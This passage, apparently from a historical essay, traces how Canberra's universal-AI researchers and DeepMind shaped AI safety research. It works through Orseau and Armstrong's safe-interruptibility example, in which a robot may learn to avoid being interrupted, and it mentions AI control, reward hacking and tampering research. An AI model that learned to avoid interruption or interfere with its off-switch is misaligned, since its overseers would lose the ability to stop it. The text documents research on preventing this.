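In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever became heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the team's plan to build an AI that does alignment research about as well as a person, then ask it how to align superintelligence. The 2018 agenda had already used an agent that writes research papers as an example of recursive reward modelling. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI leader Jan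 Leike resigns*. He joined Anthropic the same month and now co-leads its Alignment Science team.

Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview for the AXRP podcast, had moved from Canberra to the University of California, Berkeley, for a doctorate. Michael Cohen completed a doctorate at Oxford, then worked with Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

Buck Shlegeris, a friend of Leike's from Canberra, became chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for work on AI control, the approach behind the second line of defence in DeepMind's 2025 plan. He also co-wrote a 2018 paper with Christiano and Amodei on iterated amplification, a general method that includes recursive reward modelling. He therefore contributed to ideas that DeepMind uses, although he did not study AIXI as a doctoral student or work on DeepMind's safety team.

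### How much did the group shape DeepMind's agenda?

The careers show that people moved, but they do not show that DeepMind's research would have been different without Canberra. A rival explanation is that its safety agenda came mainly from deep learning and from FHI. Three facts support it:

- Researchers had trained agents on human preferences for years before 2017, and deep learning made the method powerful. Universal AI supplied neither part.
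- Leike and colleagues acknowledge that Amodei and others had already described many of the practical problems in 2016, including reward hacking and unsafe exploration.
- Leike turned to experiments after working at FHI, and said in 2018 that DeepMind's safety team collaborated with both FHI and OpenAI.

This explanation fits reward modelling well, but research on tampering less well. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues, including Everitt, tested decoupled approval at DeepMind, adapting an idea that Everitt and Hutter had helped develop in Canberra. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had eight authors, including Leike, Everitt, Orseau and Legg.

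In 2016, Orseau at DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong at FHI published work on safe interruptibility. They asked how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, people bring the robot back in, so it may learn to stay indoors.

Suppose that sorting is worth 0.6 and fetching a box is worth 1, but on half of its trips people bring the robot back with nothing. SARSA takes the forced returns into account, so it values going out at

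$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0.5$$

and stays inside. Q-learning ignores the interruptions, so it values going out at 1 and keeps fetching boxes. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it still gets enough chances to explore, and that a small change to SARSA gives it the same property.

Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether safe interruptibility is possible in Hutter's much larger class of environments. A paper drawing only on FHI's work and mainstream reinforcement learning could have left this question out. They showed that an ideal agent that keeps exploring can be safely interruptible in any deterministic computable environment. Armstrong had worked for years at FHI on how to make an agent indifferent to interference, but this part of the answer depended on universal AI.

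The case is better evidence for the influence of Hutter's theory than for that of the Canberra group. Orseau had not studied in Canberra, and he and Ring had published on universal agents and delusion boxes in 2011, before the group began its safety research. In 2018, Leike and colleagues cited safe interruptibility as an example of a property that designers can specify formally and build into an agent, but they mainly proposed using feedback to teach the agent not to interfere with its off-switch.
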